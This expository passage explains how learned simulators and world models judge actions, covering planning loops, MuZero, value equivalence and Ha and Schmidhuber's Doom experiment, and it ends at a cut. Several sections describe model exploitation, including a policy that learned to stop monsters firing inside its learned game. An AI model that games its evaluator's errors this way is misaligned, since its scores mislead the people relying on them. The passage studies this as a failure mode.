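# Learned simulators and world models as judges of real-world actions

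## How a simulator can judge actions before they are taken

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action in a given situation. For instance, a robot's world model can take a camera image and a proposed arm movement and predict what the camera would show afterwards. World models are one kind of simulator, which is anything that computes the consequences of actions without carrying them out, including physics programs that engineers write by hand. A machine can use a simulator to judge actions before taking them. It generates several candidate actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and carries out only the action with the best score.

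The idea of testing actions in a model predates learned simulators. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. He justified models mostly by their low cost. Shipbuilders designed the *Queen Mary* with the help of a model in a tank because the model was cheaper and more convenient than an Atlantic liner. Craik also warned that any working model is only an analogy and is "bound somewhere to break down".

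### The planning loop

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, calls the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. The state is the environment's situation at a given moment. When the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state (a transition) and returns a reward, a number that measures how good the step was for the task. A policy is a rule or network that picks an action based on the current state.

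Planners usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A plan that earns r₀, r₁ and r₂ then has the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂. The value of a state is the discounted total an agent can expect to collect from that state onward under a given policy.

The loop then runs as follows:

1. Observe the current situation.
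2. Generate candidate action sequences, each H steps long. H is the horizon.
3. Run each candidate through the simulator, which predicts the state after the first action, uses that prediction as the starting point for the second, and so on. Such a chain of predictions is a rollout.
4. Score each rollout, by adding up its discounted rewards or by measuring how close it comes to a goal.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence and drop the rest.
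6. Observe what really happened and plan again from there.

In model-predictive control, a planner carries out only the start of its plan, then makes a new plan from a fresh observation. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that each new observation lets the planner make up for prediction errors and outside disturbances.

Planners get their candidate actions in different ways. Many use the cross-entropy method, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The planner samples a batch of action sequences, scores them in the model, shifts its sampling towards the highest-scoring sequences and samples again. Other planners take their candidates from a trained policy, and the game-playing program MuZero builds a tree of possible moves.

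*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured how much it helps to replan from a real observation after every step, using sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks. Its world model made predictions in a latent space, a compressed numerical representation of the camera image. When the planner was given only the first image and then relied on its own predictions, it succeeded in 23% of episodes. Replanning from a real observation at every step raised that to 30%. The gain was so small because the planner planned five steps ahead while the tasks took 16 to 53. Fresh observations correct the starting point of the next plan, but they can't help much if the plan stops far short of the goal. When the planner planned thirty steps ahead, replanning raised success from 36% to 52%.

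### A two-step example

Suppose a delivery robot has to bring a parcel to a bench. It can start down a long corridor, drive up a ramp or wait for the lift. The planner looks two steps ahead and uses a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The rewards, which are invented for this example, add credit for progress and subtract energy use.

| First action | Predicted next state | Reward now | Best reward one step later | Predicted total | Real total |
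|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | At the far door | −1 | 6 | −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Ramp | At the top of the ramp | −2 | 10 | −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.0 | −2.0 |
| Lift | In the lift | 0 | 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 2.7 |

The simulator gets one transition wrong because its training data came from dry days and today the ramp is wet. The planner picks the ramp because the simulator predicts it will earn 7.0. Instead, the robot slides back to the bottom, where no next step earns more than 0, and it ends up with −2.0. The corridor would have earned 4.4. The simulator was too optimistic about the ramp by 9.0 points.

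A simulator's error affects the decision only if it changes which candidate scores highest. If the robot slips with probability p, the ramp's real expected total is 7 − 9p, and the ramp stays the best choice until p passes about 29%. A simulator that leaves out a 20% chance of slipping overestimates the ramp's total but still picks the best action. If it leaves out a 35% chance, it picks the ramp when another action would be better.

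Replanning does not help the robot either. At the bottom of the ramp, it observes its true position, runs the same simulator, gets 7.0 for the ramp again and drives back up. The simulator itself has to change, for example by learning from the failed attempt.

The model can also err in the opposite direction. If the lift would really lead to a reward of 8, for a total of 7.2, the planner would still predict 2.7 and never take it, so no observation would contradict the prediction. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, another chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, shows both cases with agents that keep updating their models as they move through a maze. In one maze, the short path closes after 1,000 steps and a longer one opens. The agents wander behind the barrier for a while, earning nothing, and then find the new route. In the other maze, a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps while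 the old path stays open, and two of the three agents never switch to it. Their models contained no shortcut, so more planning made them less likely to step in that direction and find it.

An overestimate of how well an action will turn out tends to be corrected when the agent takes the action and sees the result, provided the agent survives. Such a mistake wastes time in a maze, but it may make a real robot lose the parcel it is carrying.

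### Simulator, score and planner

The simulator predicts an action's outcome, the score turns that outcome into a number, and the planner generates candidate actions and picks one. The simulator and score together form the evaluator, which judges actions. Researchers use these terms loosely, and some count rewards as part of the world model. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Agentic World Modeling*, treat the policy, reward and discount factor as separate components that use the world model's predictions.

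*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) points out that when a model of the world's dynamics is separate from the reward function, a planner can reuse the model for a new task by changing only the reward. *PlayPolicy* (2026), a robot system that learns from recorded play, has this separation: information about the goal enters only through the reward, and not through the world model or the policy that proposes actions.

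Testing a planner with an exact simulator can show whether its failures come from the world model or from the score. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced their learned world model with the benchmark's own physics simulator, which made every prediction exact, and scored candidates by their distance from the target. With five-step rollouts, the planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead, but in only 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. With the learned world model, it succeeded in 40% at twenty steps, almost the same rate, so the score was at fault. A gripper may have to move away from the target before it can grasp anything, and a distance score penalizes that detour. When the target is far beyond the end of the rollout, good and bad candidates also finish at about the same distance from it.

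### Searching before each action, or practising beforehand

The methods described so far use decision-time planning, in which the planner runs a new search through the simulator before each real action. The main alternative is training in imagination, in which simulated experience trains a policy that later acts without searching. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes the two by timing, and uses the term "background planning" for methods that improve the agent with a model while it is not interacting with the real environment.

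Decision-time planning requires computation at every step, but behaviour can change as soon as the model or the goal does. A policy trained in imagination selects actions immediately, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that what it learned depends strongly on the quality of the world model. If the simulator modelled the ramp incorrectly throughout training, the policy will still favour ramps in the real building, and correcting the simulator won't change that until somebody retrains the policy.

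Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that background planning did better than decision-time planning in the classical versions of both. In the modern versions, decision-time planning did as well or better, including when the agent had to transfer what it had learned to a new setting.

### Why real actions are not moves in a game

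A chess program has the exact rules, can take back any move it tries, and needs almost no time or computation to try one. Real systems rarely offer any of this. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine obstacles and found common themes behind them: there is seldom a good simulator, the system behaves partly at random and changes over time, safety constraints are strict, and running the system is slow or expensive. Sensors, motors and rewards may also respond with long delays. Zhu adds that many physical situations cannot be reset to the same starting point, so the experiment can't simply be repeated. The situations also can't be listed in advance, because the next kitchen, for example, has a different layout and different objects.

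In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) observes that AI systems became superhuman in Go, competition mathematics and competitive programming, where actions take little time and few resources. As of February 2026, she saw no comparable success in robotics, machine-learning engineering or laboratory science. The learning algorithms are much the same in both groups, so she concludes that the bottleneck is the time and resources that interaction requires. Robots act in real time, a single action in machine-learning engineering (training a model) can take days, and validating a scientific result can take months.

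Slow feedback lengthens training and also makes results out of date, because the learner keeps updating its policy while it waits. Each result then reflects the behaviour of an older policy. The usual correction weights each experience by the ratio of the new policy's probability of the action to the old policy's, but this ratio can grow or shrink exponentially over many updates. If each update raised the probability by 5%, the ratio after 100 updates would be about 130, and a handful of old experiences would dominate the learning. Practising in the real world can also cause harm, even when an agent acts quickly. For example, few people would let a computer-using agent practise on their real bank account.

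Yang proposes that agents practise mostly in a world model and use the real world sparingly, to collect data and check results. The real data should then improve both the world model and the agent. She also wants the model to predict how much time and computation an action will take, so that an agent can try less demanding options first.

Yang's diagnosis is plausible, but the fields it compares differ in more than cost. Go and competitive programming also have exact rules and results that a program can check, and a world model of a chemistry laboratory would supply neither. A world model also needs training data, and the fields where real experiments cost the most have the least of it. Yang concedes this for science and engineering, and proposes that laboratories start logging their work systematically and that researchers label existing video with the actions it shows. She also warns that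 agents can exploit a simulator's quirks, that errors can compound over long horizons, and that video models can hallucinate. In her own experiment, the training loss of video models kept falling as they grew from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, but this does not show whether bigger models judge actions better. When Alrasheed and colleagues made their predictor 81 times larger, it predicted better but could not rank actions any further ahead.

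### Three limits, and the question

One limit on how well a simulator can judge actions is its fidelity, or how closely its predictions match what really happens. Accuracy over a single step is not enough, because in a rollout every error becomes part of the input to the next prediction.

Model exploitation means choosing actions that score well because the simulator is wrong about them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second is actually better. The ramp and the corridor are such a pair. Search makes the problem worse because the planner picks the highest score, which is likely to be an overestimate. For example, if 100 equally good candidates have scores with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score will be about 2.5 points too high on average.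 With ten candidates, it would be about 1.5 points too high.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations and actions in a model's training data and those the planner uses the model to evaluate. Sometimes the world causes it, as with the wet ramp, but often the planner does. *Back on Track* (2026), which uses a world model to get a robot policy out of trouble, describes how implausible candidate actions push the model outside its training data and produce errors that the search then exploits. Its method samples candidates around the action that the robot's ordinary policy outputs. This reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and the candidates must still vary enough to include a way out.

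How much searching through a simulator can improve on the proposing model's unaided choices depends on how often the model's proposals work and how well the simulator evaluates them. If each of N proposals works with probability p, independently of the others, a perfect evaluator finds a working one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With eight proposals, that is 83% for p = 20% but only 0.8% for p = 0.1%. An evaluator that picks at random leaves the success rate at p, and one that systematically prefers bad actions pushes it below p. A planner that searches beyond the model's proposals can find actions the model would never suggest, but the simulator has the least data on those actions.

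Alrasheed and colleagues tested a world model as a judge of actions proposed by a fixed policy. The policy was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements, and the world model chose among eight of its proposals at each step. Success on the sixteen simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On seven tasks with room for improvement, the learned world model achieved 82% of the gain from using the exact physics simulator, while an untrained predictor did worse than the policy alone. The world model scored proposals against nearby intermediate targets that the experimenters took from expert demonstrations, which made the selection easier. Success rose from 25% to 49% on variants of familiar tasks. On tasks with new objects or new movements, the policy proposed almost nothing useful, and success stayed near zero with or without the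 world model.

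## MuZero: planning with a model that predicts only what the search needs

MuZero is a program that learns its own simulator of a game and searches through it before each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues presented it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) as the successor to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero had the rules built in and used them to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognize the end of a game. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the position on the real board, but inside its search it uses the learned model instead of the rules.

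MuZero's model predicts only what the search uses: the reward, the value of a position and the moves worth trying. It does not predict the next observation, as many world models do.

### Three learned functions

MuZero consists of three neural networks that train together:

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Atari video games, its input is the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions, and its output is a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell.
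- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). The search applies it repeatedly to look further ahead.
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). The policy, which researchers call the policy prior, gives each action a probability before any search.

MuZero's hidden state does not have to resemble the board or the screen, or contain enough information to redraw it. It can therefore leave out an explosion that has no effect on the score. But because the hidden state only has to hold what matters for one particular score, MuZero would generally need retraining for a new goal.

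### One search, worked by hand

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures, with the current position at the root and an action on each branch. Older versions estimated the value of a new position by playing random moves from it. MuZero uses the predicted value instead.

Each pass through the tree, called a simulation, has three stages. In selection, the search starts at the root and follows the highest-scoring action at each position until it reaches an action it has not tried. In expansion, the dynamics function computes the result of that action, and the prediction function supplies a value and a policy for the new position. In backup, the search adds up the discounted rewards along the path and the discounted value at its end, and uses the total to update the average value of each action on the path.

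During selection, the score of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × √ΣN / (1 + N(s, a)) × c

Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that took this action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it starts at 0. P(s, a) is the action's probability under the policy prior. N(s, a) counts the action's visits, and ΣN is the total for all actions in that state. The fraction grows when the search visits other actions and shrinks when it visits this one. The factor c starts at 1.25 and rises to only about 1.29 after 800 visits. The search mostly follows the prior at first, and the average results count for more as visits accumulate.

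Suppose a puzzle offers three moves, left, right and up, with priors of 50%, 40% and 10%. The only reward is 1 point for solving it, with no discount, so a position's value is the chance of solving the puzzle from there. The values in the last column are invented. All scores are 0 before the first visit, and in this example the tie goes to the move with the highest prior.

| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Score of up | Move followed | Value of the new position |
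|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.13 | Left | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.18 | Right | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.22 | Right | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.25 | Right | 0.6 |

In simulation 2, left scores 0.4 + 0.5 × (√1)/2 × 1.25 = 0.71. The search goes left again, looks one move deeper and finds a position worth 0.2, so left's average falls to 0.3. In simulation 3, left scores 0.3 + 0.5 × (√2)/3 × 1.25 = 0.59, while right, still untried, scores 0.4 × √2 × 1.25 = 0.71. The search switches to right and stays there because right's results are good. After five simulations, left has two visits and an average of 0.3, and right has three visits and an average of 0.7.

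MuZero then draws its real move at random in proportion to the visit counts, here 40% left and 60% right. It can favor the most-visited move more strongly by first raising each count to the power 1/T, with T below 1. During Atari training, T fell from 1 to 0.25, and at 0.25 MuZero would move right 84% of the time in this example. Up gets no visits, so the choice here doesn't depend on whether the dynamics function would have predicted its outcome correctly.

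### How search results become training targets

After each game or stretch of play, MuZero stores the observations, actions, rewards and search results. Training picks a stored moment, computes its hidden state and runs the dynamics function forward five steps, using the actions that the program really took. The loss compares the predictions at each step k with what happened:

L = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)] + λ‖θ‖², for k from 0 to 5

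Here ℓʳ, ℓᵛ and ℓᵖ measure the errors in reward, value and policy, and the last term discourages large network weights θ. The target for the reward is the observed reward u. The target for the value, z, is the final result in a board game (−1, 0 or +1). In Atari, it is the next ten rewards plus the search's value estimate for the position ten steps later, all discounted:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν₁₀

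The policy target, π, is the search's distribution of visits. In the puzzle, training would move the prior from 50%, 40% and 10% towards 40%, 60% and 0%. The next search in a similar position then starts from a better guess and can use its simulations to make finer distinctions. Schrittwieser and colleagues also built a variant, MuZero Reanalyze, that searches old positions again with the latest network to get fresh targets without playing more games.

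The loss has no term for predicting the next screen. It also provides no direct evidence about actions the program never took, because the five-step runs follow the recorded actions.

### The original results, with more search and with less

In 2019, MuZero showed that a program could plan at the highest level with a learned model. With 800 simulations per move, it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go, although AlphaZero searched with the exact rules.

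Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero on 57 Atari games, scoring each result on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. MuZero's median was 2,041%, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier system, which had no world model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. MuZero Reanalyze, using only 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of the usual amount, reached a median of 731%, against 431% for the best earlier system with that much data. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, where points are rare, MuZero scored 0, while the human testers scored 4,753 and 6,464.

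Extra search helped far more in Go than in Atari. The Go network had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. When the researchers gave it up to 10 seconds per move, its play kept improving and matched that of AlphaZero's search with a perfect model. In Atari, scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the gain was smaller because the Atari model was less accurate. Playing from the policy network alone also worked well in Atari.

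Search during training mattered more. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, the researchers removed the search and replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values without a model. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Yet MuZero could learn the game with only six simulations per move, fewer than the eight possible actions.

Later systems mostly removed restrictions from MuZero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes several of them. Stochastic MuZero handles games of chance such as backgammon, and Sampled MuZero handles very large or continuous sets of actions, such as motor settings. MuZero Unplugged learns from recorded data. EfficientZero adds a loss that compares the predicted next hidden state with the hidden state computed from the real next observation, so the dynamics function also learns from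 steps where the score provides little information. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero and MuZero methods on Go, Othello and Atari, lists EfficientZero and Gumbel MuZero as improvements in learning efficiency. Gumbel MuZero played strong Go with as few as two or four simulations per move.

### When a wrong model gives the right values

A model that predicts only rewards, values and policies may be quite wrong about how the world moves. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this does no harm. They start from the Bellman update, which estimates a state's value under a policy π from the value estimates v of the states that can follow it:

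(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

A is an action drawn from the policy, S′ is the next state, and E is the average over both. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same updates for every pair of a policy and a function from those sets.

For example, suppose an action really leads to a state worth 5 points, but the model predicts an even chance of landing in a state worth 2 or a state worth 8. The average is 5, so the model values the action correctly even though it predicts the wrong states. Now suppose the agent finds a better way to play from the state worth 8, which raises that state's value to 20. The action still leads to the state worth 5, but the model now values the action at 11, so it is no longer value equivalent under the new policy.

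Each policy or function added to the sets rules out more wrong models. Grimm and colleagues proved that if the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model remains. A small network may not have the capacity to represent a perfect model, so they argue that it should use its capacity to predict the values the planner will need. In their experiments on small navigation and control tasks, models trained this way led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had little capacity.

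A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), required only that the model give each policy its correct long-run value. Many models can meet this condition even for all policies at once, and an optimal policy in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. One such model of a four-room maze let the agent move diagonally, which the real maze forbids. Its errors balanced out, so every policy had the same value in the model as in the maze.

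The guarantee requires correct values for every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always picks the same action in the same state. An error in the value of the best policy alone can make the planner miss it. MuZero's training falls far short of this requirement. Grimm and colleagues simplified the algorithm, assumed that value errors are smooth, and showed that minimizing MuZero's loss also reduces the value-equivalence error, but only for the current policy. They then added a loss for stored past policies, which gave a small but significant improvement on Atari. The theory therefore explains how MuZero can work without predicting screens, but it does not guarantee that the model can correctly evaluate a plan unlike anything the program has played.

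### How the model judges unfamiliar plans

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the rewards MuZero's model predicted for a given series of actions with the rewards the real environment gave. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game *Breakout*, and saved the networks at many points during training.

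The model was very accurate about the agent's own behaviour over one or a few steps. Its error grew steadily with the horizon, even though the researchers tested it only up to the horizon used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in *Breakout*). So the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

They then evaluated every possible action sequence of a fixed length, eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error on it. This held in all three and at different stages of training.

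No sensible agent would choose many of those series, so He and colleagues also asked the more practical question of whether a model from early in training can accurately evaluate the better policy that the same agent will have later. This matters because a planner can't find a better policy by searching harder if its model undervalues that policy. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. The effect was weaker in *Breakout*, perhaps because five steps are too few for good and bad play to earn different rewards.

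To see how this affects planning, the researchers replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions, so that the search explored freely. To isolate the model's contribution, they also removed the value network and judged positions by random play inside the model. Free search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though far worse than with the exact simulator, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and *Breakout*. When they restored the policy prior, planning with the model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with the exact simulator did. In *Breakout*, planning with the model never outperformed the prior.

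These planning tests were harder than MuZero's normal use because they ran the model 16 to 128 steps ahead, whereas MuZero can normally stop early and rely on its value network. Complete agents, which include the value network, did substantially better with search than without it throughout training. The tests are still strong evidence against treating the learned model as a general substitute for the game.

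In AlphaZero, the policy prior saves time by directing the search to promising moves. In MuZero, it also keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the model made smaller errors on the action sequences explored when the search used the prior. The prior therefore limits model exploitation, but it also makes the search less likely to find a good plan that differs greatly from the agent's usual behavior.

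### What planning adds in training and at decision time

If the model supports so little free planning, the search must be helping in some other way. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated three uses of search in MuZero: computing training targets, choosing actions during training and choosing actions in the final test. They tested different combinations of these uses on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated body control, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9 × 9 board. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0% and complete MuZero gets 100%.

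| Where the program used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (the model looks one step ahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and the final test | 100% |

Most of the gain comes from search during training, which gives the policy better targets to learn from and leads the program into more useful situations. By the end of training, the policy network has learned most of what search can add. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot (a task in which a two-link pendulum must swing upright), where search during the final test still helped a great deal. This fits the original finding that extra search time improves play in Go and does so much less in Atari.

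Deeper search often added little. When the researchers limited the tree to two steps during training, performance barely fell on most tasks and stayed reasonable even in Sokoban and Go. Raising the final search to 625 simulations per move lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points compared with the normal setting, possibly because model errors compounded.

Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. The score on *Ms. Pac-Man* more than doubled, but the simulator also contained information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again. So for most of these tasks, the model's accuracy did not limit the trained program's performance.

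Another test shows that the value network can be the weak part. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and doesn't use the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even with the exact simulator. The value network had rarely been trained on the situations that follow unlikely actions, so it gave some bad actions high values and the search picked them.

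To test whether planning helps in new surroundings, the researchers also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified *Pac-Man* and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with the exact simulator helped more, particularly for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved.

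These results weaken a common argument for world models, that an agent with a good model can handle a new situation by planning. MuZero's policy and value networks also have to generalize, and Hamrick and colleagues remark that if they do, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model for generalization. The study covers one algorithm on single tasks in mostly predictable environments, so its results may not apply to other planners. It does suggest that a model can be more useful for training an agent than for judging actions when the agent has to choose one. Dreamer, another system, uses its learned model only for training.

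### Video compression

In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) applied MuZero to a practical problem outside games. For each frame of a video, an encoder has to pick a number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely to compress the frame. A lower number gives a better picture but uses more data. The goal is the best picture quality within a size limit for the whole video.

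This requires planning because all the frames share one budget. If a clip starts with a person talking and ends with fast sports footage, using too much of the budget on the talking leaves too little for the sports. Later frames also reuse parts of earlier ones, so a poor early frame can make later ones worse.

The researchers first tried a standard reward that subtracts a penalty for exceeding the size limit, but the right penalty differs from video to video, and this version trained poorly. They then kept a running average of the program's past quality and overshoot for each combination of video and size limit. The program earned +1 for doing better than these averages and −1 for doing worse, with quality counting only once it stayed within the limit.

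MuZero ran 200 simulations for each choice while collecting training data. It also learned to predict several measurements of the encoding besides policy and value, which gave it more to learn from than the final score. On 3,062 five-second test clips, the trained system encoded video with 6.28% less data on average than the encoder's usual control method for the same measured quality, and it kept to the size limits better. This test did not measure live video traffic.

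### What the successes relied on

In all of these cases, a program could compute the score exactly. Games have winners and points, and an encoder can count bits and compare the compressed picture with the original. But the compression team still had to redesign the reward before MuZero could learn from it, and the score in *Montezuma's Revenge* was useless for learning because MuZero almost never earned any points.

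Trials were also easy to run in large numbers. At Atari's 60 frames per second, the 20 billion frames MuZero used for each game amount to more than ten years of continuous play, and even the 200 million frames of MuZero Reanalyze amount to 39 days. For each board game, 1,000 of Google's AI chips generated games while 16 trained the networks. The compression program could encode the same clip repeatedly, and a bad attempt wasted only some computing time.

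Finally, real play kept correcting the model. The playing program received new network weights every 1,000 training steps. If the model overrated a move, the program soon played it, and the real result went into the training data. This kept the model accurate about the program's behaviour as it changed. A planner that stops learning and starts searching far from its past behaviour no longer gets these corrections. Free search in He and colleagues' experiment came close to this situation and failed in two of the three environments.

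## Dreamer: learning to act inside a learned simulator

Dreamer is a family of programs that learn a world model and train a policy inside it. The finished policy acts without searching, so the world model is used to judge actions only during training. Danijar Hafner and colleagues published the first version in 2019 and the fourth in 2025. The idea is older, and a 2018 experiment with the video game *Doom* had already exposed its main weakness.

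### Dyna: imagined steps between real ones

In 1990, Richard Sutton introduced Dyna, a design in which an agent mixes real steps with imagined ones. After each real step, the agent records in its world model which state and reward followed the action. It then takes k imagined steps, each time picking a state, choosing an action with its current policy and reading the result from the model. It learns from real and imagined steps in the same way, by moving the value of the old state closer to the reward plus γ times the value of the new state.

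In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested this in a maze of 6 by 9 squares, with 1 point for reaching the goal. With 100 imagined steps per real step, the agent usually found the shortest path by its fourth trip. An agent without imagined steps improved far more slowly.

The reward arrives only at the end of the first trip, so the agent learns only about the last square before the goal. Without imagined steps, each further trip extends this knowledge by one square. Imagined steps let the agent go over remembered moves until its value estimates have spread back from the goal. If the last square has a value of 1 and γ is 0.9, the square before it has a value of 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. Halfway through its second trip, the agent with 100 imagined steps already had a policy for much of the maze.

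Sutton's model was a table of past results, so as long as the maze stayed the same, it could hardly be wrong about a move the agent had made. In the maze where a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, the only agent that found it used a version of Dyna that added a bonus for retrying actions. The bonus grew with the square root of the time since the agent had last tried the action in the real maze. This agent earned slightly less reward while the maze stayed the same, because it kept rechecking moves that didn't help.

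### A policy that worked only in the learned game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a world model from neural networks and trained a policy entirely inside it. They tested this approach on Take Cover, a *Doom* scenario in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 attempts exceeds 750.

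The researchers first recorded 10,000 attempts with random actions. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, which carries a memory from step to step, learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player dies. Together the two networks formed a learned version of the game. The policy had only 1,088 adjustable numbers, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for the settings that kept the player alive longest in the learned game.

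In some attempts during early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, the player could make it vanish by moving a certain way. The real game has no such trick. *AI Finds A Way* retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game" (2026), and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites it as a source for the term model exploitation.

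Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the failure. The world model only approximates the game, and a policy can steer it into situations far from the training data, where its predictions are wrong. The policy also received the second network's memory as an input, so it could learn to manipulate the simulation directly, like a player with access to the game engine's internal memory.

Their remedy was to make the learned game more random. The second network outputs a probability distribution for the next frame instead of a single prediction. The distribution has several peaks, which can stand for different events, such as a monster firing or not firing. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how the learned game draws from this distribution. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales, much as MuZero does with its visit counts. If a monster has a 5% chance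 of firing at τ = 1, that becomes practically zero at τ = 0.1 and about 9% at τ = 1.3.

The researchers trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game. The figures after ± show the spread between attempts. The last column, optimism, shows how much better the policy did in the learned game than in the real one.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game | Optimism |
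|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 | – |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the player did. The policy trained in that game survived there for the full time in most attempts, but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. Training at a temperature of 1.15 produced a policy that beat the public leaderboard's best score of 820.

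Randomness helped partly because it brought the fireballs back, which gave the policy something to practise on. It also made tricks unreliable, because a movement that makes a fireball vanish only when the network responds in one particular way will often fail when the response varies, whereas ordinary dodging works against many different fireballs. The policy succeeded in the real game even though the world model often generated the wrong number of monsters, so the policy did not need an accurate picture of everything in the room.

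Raising the temperature also made the learned game harder and less realistic. Fireballs moved more erratically than in the real game, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. Between 1.15 and 1.30, the real score fell by about 340 steps, although the results also became much steadier. The researchers had to tune the temperature, and they couldn't rely on scores in the learned game to do it, because the policies that scored highest there scored lowest in the real game. They found that 1.15 was the best setting by trying every policy in the real game, which is harmless in *Doom* but might not be with a robot.

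Random play gave enough training data for this simple task. For harder ones, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a cycle in which the agent acts in the real environment, improves its world model with the new data and practises in the model. The first three versions of Dreamer work this way.

### Dreamer's world model

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) presented the first Dreamer. The second version introduced discrete latent representations, according to *KAN-Dreamer* (2025). *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third, DreamerV3, which works as follows.

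The world model is a recurrent state-space model. It summarizes the situation at time t in two parts:

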